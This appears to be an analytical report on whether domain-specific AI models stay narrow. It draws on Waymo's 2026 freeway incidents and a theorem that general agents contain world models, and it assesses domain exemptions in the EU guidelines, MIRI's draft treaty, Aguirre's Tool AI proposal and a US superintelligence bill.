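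Waymo's problems in 2026 mostly involved unusual situations. SFist (2026) reported that in May the company stopped using freeways in four areas because its software needed to improve in construction zones. A day earlier, it had suspended all service in four other cities because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into flooded areas. In June, Waymo reported more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, and it resumed freeway rides later in the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

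On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody was hurt on November 5 and there were no collisions. It stopped freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

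We can't judge from the 82% figure how serious these failures are, because its human benchmark leaves out freeways. They resemble what we would expect if the AI-complete argument were right. A person who has never seen a rolling police block can guess its purpose, and so can work out that overtaking would defeat it. But the car may have failed for a simpler reason, such as mistaking the patrol cars for slow traffic, and more examples of police blocks in training might fix the problem. The failure to respect closed lanes, at least, was not easy to fix, since it had persisted through a recall.

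### How much Waymo relies on general models

Waymo's system also combines driving data with more general training. In December 2025, the company described a driving model with two main parts. One combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. Waymo uses the vision-language model's general knowledge for rare situations, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. The simulator can create events that Waymo's cars have hardly ever recorded, such as a tornado.

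Waymo therefore uses broadly pretrained models both in the car and to train the car's software. It doesn't publish how much safer this pretraining makes the cars, and many of the 271 million miles were driven before these announcements. The company evidently thinks general knowledge helps with rare events, which fits the AI-complete argument better than the crash statistics do. To measure the value of this pretraining, Waymo could train two copies of the same network on the same driving data, one starting from random weights and the other from Gemini's, and compare them on scenes new to both.

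Waymo's earlier research model, EMMA, which was also built on Gemini, gives some evidence of transfer within driving. Training it on route planning, object detection and road mapping together improved its performance on all three. Since these tasks are all part of driving, the result is little evidence of ability outside it.

### A theorem about agents and world models

The examples so far don't settle whether broad competence requires a world model or only a large enough collection of habits. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent machine can react directly to the world without storing a model of it. Gato seems to support this view, since its developers trained it to choose actions but not to predict its next observation.

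In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent which can achieve enough goals in an environment must have learned how that environment behaves. Their environment has a fixed set of possible states. Each time the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

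A goal can consist of several steps in order, and its depth n is the number of steps. A goal can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to repair a machine by a fixed series of actions or else find an engineer. The agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. The theorem is that if this holds for every goal up to depth n, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

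|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.216 | 0.648 |
| 101 | 0.068 | 0.205 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.065 |

Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it can sometimes achieve very long goals.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and the observer wants to find this number by watching the agent. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the lever work at most k times in ten pulls, or press a blue button and then have it work more than k times. An ideal agent presses blue when k is 6, because the lever has a 65% chance of working more than six times. It presses red when k is 7, because the chance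 of more than seven is only 38%. From the switch between 6 and 7, the observer can infer that the lever's probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, the range would be about a tenth as wide. The agent couldn't keep choosing the right button without information about the lever's probability, even though it never states one.

### Why short-sighted agents escape

If n is 1, the formula divides by zero and puts no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action can act perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities, so a better formula would not solve the problem.

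If the agent wants a door open after one action and can use either of two levers, it only has to know which lever is more likely to work. It would choose the first lever whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.4 or 0.02 and 0.01. Longer goals let the observer compare one lever with a fixed count, such as seven successes in ten, and so work out the lever's actual probability from the agent's bets.

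A language model is trained to predict one token at a time, so its training is in a sense short-sighted. But the model gives a probability for each possible next token, so it is already a one-step model of text. Neither theorem can establish whether it also contains a model of the glasses and guests the text describes.

### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state, that it can get from any state to any other, that the environment's probabilities never change, and that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. On real streets, an agent can't observe the whole state, and the probabilities do change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to settings with hidden information and randomness.

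The proof also requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of n goals, rather than at every goal. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. Their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This result is encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

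The theorem leaves a larger gap for rare events. With depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore be highly competent and know almost nothing about an event that happens once in a thousand times. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Waymo's cars, but the same pattern would explain how a driver could have an excellent average record and still mishandle a police block.

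The "world" in the theorem is only the agent's environment. An agent that could bring about any legal arrangement of chess pieces would have to contain a model of chess, but not of law or French. The theorem supports the idea that wide competence needs wide knowledge, but it doesn't show that narrow training produces either. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple tasks could in principle give an agent enough knowledge to handle any goal in the same environment. They caution that the proof shows only that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

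Richens and colleagues combine their result with earlier work to show that moving to a changed environment takes even more knowledge. Suppose that in one factory a warning light is on exactly when a motor is hot. A robot that never leaves the factory can achieve all its goals there without knowing which causes which. In another factory, where the light has a separate switch, the robot would need to know that turning off the light doesn't cool the motor.

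## What the evidence implies for a halt on general training that exempts domain models

Some proposals would stop developers from training more capable general models but let them keep training models for a single field, such as medicine or driving. This exemption assumes that a model trained for one field is capable only in that field. The assumption is sound for a chess engine but much weaker for a medical model that began as a language model, because that model was general before its medical training started.

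### Chess, weather and speech in the EU guidelines

The EU's AI Act doesn't halt any training, but it gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Someone therefore has to decide which models are general. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a rule of thumb with two conditions:

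- Training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer).
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can make images or videos from text.

The draft figure was 10²² operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. A common estimate for training is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with one billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens would take 10²³ operations.

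The European Commission emphasises language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission considers no other kind of output as versatile. This view fits the difference between GPT-3, which could attempt almost any written task, and Evo 2, which could learn new rules but only in strings of DNA letters.

The guidelines also give examples of models that fall outside the definition, including these three, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP:

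- A model for playing chess or video games can't generate language, images or video from text, and does only a narrow set of tasks.
- A model of weather or physical systems is outside for the same reasons.
- A model that transcribes speech meets both conditions, since it writes text, but is still outside if transcription is all it does well.

A model for video games may be less narrow than one for chess. Chess has one set of rules, but a video game model might learn hundreds of different worlds, and developers of recent game-playing agents often start from a language model. Transcription is also less narrow than it sounds, because the recordings may cover every subject people talk about, and a network that knows the subject can better guess a mumbled word.

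The Commission's guidelines allow that training for one task can produce a general model. They exempt the transcription model only if its competence is limited to a narrow set of tasks, and they count a model as general if it doesn't meet the two conditions but turns out to have wide ability, so someone has to check what a model can do.

### Carve-outs in a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods, has drafted a treaty for an actual halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

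| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and can examine all its code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China objected. An exception could allow supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a separate article, research on applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks" is "permitted and encouraged", as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

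Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they would limit training computation instead. Computation is a poor measure of breadth. Gato's 1.18 billion weights and 524 billion tokens work out at about 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a developer could train it on all 604 tasks without seeking approval. The largest Evo 2 model has 40 billion weights and was trained only on DNA, using about 9.3 trillion letters, or roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would ban that run unless it made an exception for such models.

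This isn't necessarily a mistake, because Gato was broad but weak, and the cap is meant to keep models from becoming too capable. But it means the people granting exceptions would have to judge breadth themselves.

The exemption for research raises another difficulty, because methods developed for one field can spread to others even when the models don't. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper on translation, a specific application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. The treaty would restrict research with that effect, but a reviewer in 2016 could hardly have predicted it from a proposal for better translation.

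### Tool AI, and a bill that defines AI by ability

"Tool AI" is a broader idea than an exemption for domain models. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre opposes building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. He considers systems with only one of these features the least problematic, and gives DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as an example of a capable but narrow system. He would also allow some general systems, such as ones that answer questions but don't act on their own.

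An appendix to the essay proposes strict legal liability for AI developers, with exceptions that include one for "narrow" AI. Keep The Future Human describes narrow AI as having a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks that it is "specifically designed and trained for". AlphaGo can do only what it was designed for, but a model fine-tuned from a language model may also be able to do very different tasks, so this wording works only if someone tests what else the model can do.

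*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 US bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, relies less on a model's purpose. It would ban systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its training. The first test would allow a protein predictor without an exemption.

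The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place, and its official summary mentions no exception to this pause for domain models. Whether work on a very large DNA model had to stop would depend on how "advanced" is defined. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

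### Five projects that a domain exemption might cover

The evidence from earlier sections suggests very different risks for projects that could all claim to serve one field. The table lists them roughly from least to most likely to become general.

| Project | Training data | Starting weights | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure predictor | Protein sequences and shapes | Random | Breadth of data |
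| DNA model | Genomes of many species | Random | Presence of language |
| Driving system | Road recordings, sometimes much more | Random or from a general model | Inherited weights |
| Video model | Captioned videos of almost everything | Varies | Breadth of data |
| Scientific model built on a language model | Scientific data added to general text | From the language model | Inherited weights |

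A structure predictor such as AlphaFold 2 takes in protein sequences and produces atomic coordinates. Its training data contain nothing about law or French, and a user has no way to ask it about them. Making it general would mean replacing the data and much of the network, which amounts to training a new model.

Whether to exempt the DNA model, Evo 2, is harder to judge, because it learned to infer new rules from examples. But it learned no language, so it has none of the knowledge that people have written down. A developer could train it on text later, but the cellular automata studies suggest that the earlier DNA training wouldn't reduce the amount of text training needed by much. Evo 2 is far larger than the networks in those studies, though, so the reduction might be bigger.

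A model whose abilities are limited to one field can still be dangerous in that field. For example, a model that designs DNA well might help someone design a pathogen. Aguirre makes a similar point about tools in general, comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

The treaty's possible exception for self-driving vehicles doesn't distinguish between systems trained only on driving data and systems built partly on general models. A network trained from random weights on road recordings may learn a good deal about how pedestrians behave, but there is no evidence that it could do much besides drive. Waymo's current design builds partly on Gemini, so it starts with some of a general model's knowledge.

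The name of the field is especially misleading for video models, because video is a format that can show anything. Veo 3 could attempt dozens of visual tasks its developers hadn't trained it for, though its results were unreliable. The Commission's rule of thumb treats large text-to-video models as general. A model trained only on traffic camera footage would belong nearer the top of the table.

A scientific model built on a pretrained language model is the clearest case of general training under a domain label, because most of the general training happened before the model specialised. MedGemma, for example, kept most of its general ability when it specialised. Further training on one subject can also improve performance in some others, as reinforcement learning on mathematics did for programming in several studies.

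The treaty covers this route through its lower limit for existing models, but that limit, 10²³ FLOP, still allows a lot of further training. A model with 14 billion weights could train on about 1.2 trillion more tokens. Small additions would go unnoticed. In the withheld-skill experiments, the 9.4 million tokens that closed half of the Rust gap took about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 1/25,000 of the amount that needs approval.

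### What an exemption could preserve, and what it could let through

The case for exempting domain models is strongest in fields where specialists lead and learn from data that general models mostly lack. Proteins are the best example. The top specialist on ProteinGym was well ahead of Claude Opus 5, and nothing suggests that it needs to gain other abilities to keep improving. Aguirre argues that science in general can advance this way, with people supplying the broad understanding. He says "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because there are human ones. He accepts that some cures would arrive later.

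Many useful specialists are also so small that they wouldn't need an exemption. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, or about 2,800 chip-hours. Eris's protein network took the equivalent of 40 hours on one advanced processor. An exemption matters mainly for the largest domain models, such as Evo 2, and for specialists built on general models.

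Many specialist models contain a language model or started from one, including the best programming contest systems, medical assistants and many robot-control models. Some of the robot models hardly worked without that pretraining. An exemption only for models trained from scratch would cover AlphaFold but not most of these. A wider exemption would cover them, but it would also let developers keep training general models by calling the work domain-specific.

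A developer could exploit the wider version deliberately by calling a broad training run medical. A developer acting in good faith could also end up training broadly. Teams that are short of data in their own field have good reason to borrow from others, as robotics laboratories did when they pooled their recordings. A company that wants its cars to understand a police officer's wave has a reason to add videos of people, then text about traffic law, then general text. Each addition may make the model more general as well as making the cars safer.

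Scher and colleagues' inspectors would have some protection against this because they could see all the data for any run above 10²² FLOP before approving it. Checking the data is easier than predicting the model's abilities, and breadth of data has been a fairly good guide to breadth of ability in the cases so far. Tests after training would also help, but a model that scores low may still be close to gaining an ability, since some networks acquired a withheld skill after very little extra training. The US bill's phrase about easy modification addresses that problem but doesn't specify how much modification counts as easy.

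### New specialists as tools for existing general models

A halt on training would not remove the general models that people already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using those. They also want to keep the benefits of services such as ChatGPT. An exempt specialist model could therefore become a tool for a general model at least as capable as today's.

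The protein design experiments are an example. A structure predictor can't choose a target, plan a project or decide what to do when a step fails. Claude can, but it relied on specialist programs to design the proteins and predict their shapes. Together they succeeded on almost every target, and nobody had to train a new general model to combine them.

The treaty's limits on computation wouldn't apply to such a combination, because they cover only training. Its list of methods for creating advanced models also leaves out anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is doing. They thought the harder task was manageable because, in August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by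 much. A mathematician has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that judgement may already be out of date.

Aguirre sees combining models as a safer way to build powerful systems. In his version, only the whole system is both highly general and highly capable. No component comes close to being both, and people can monitor how the parts work together. The protein experiments fit this less well, because one component was a general model that is highly capable by itself, and it made many of the decisions before the laboratory tests.

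When a general model uses a specialist model, the ability it gains stays close to the specialist's field, so a protein predictor won't improve Claude's legal advice. But during a halt, developers could keep adding specialists for materials, weather, chip design and other fields, and the same general model could use all of them.
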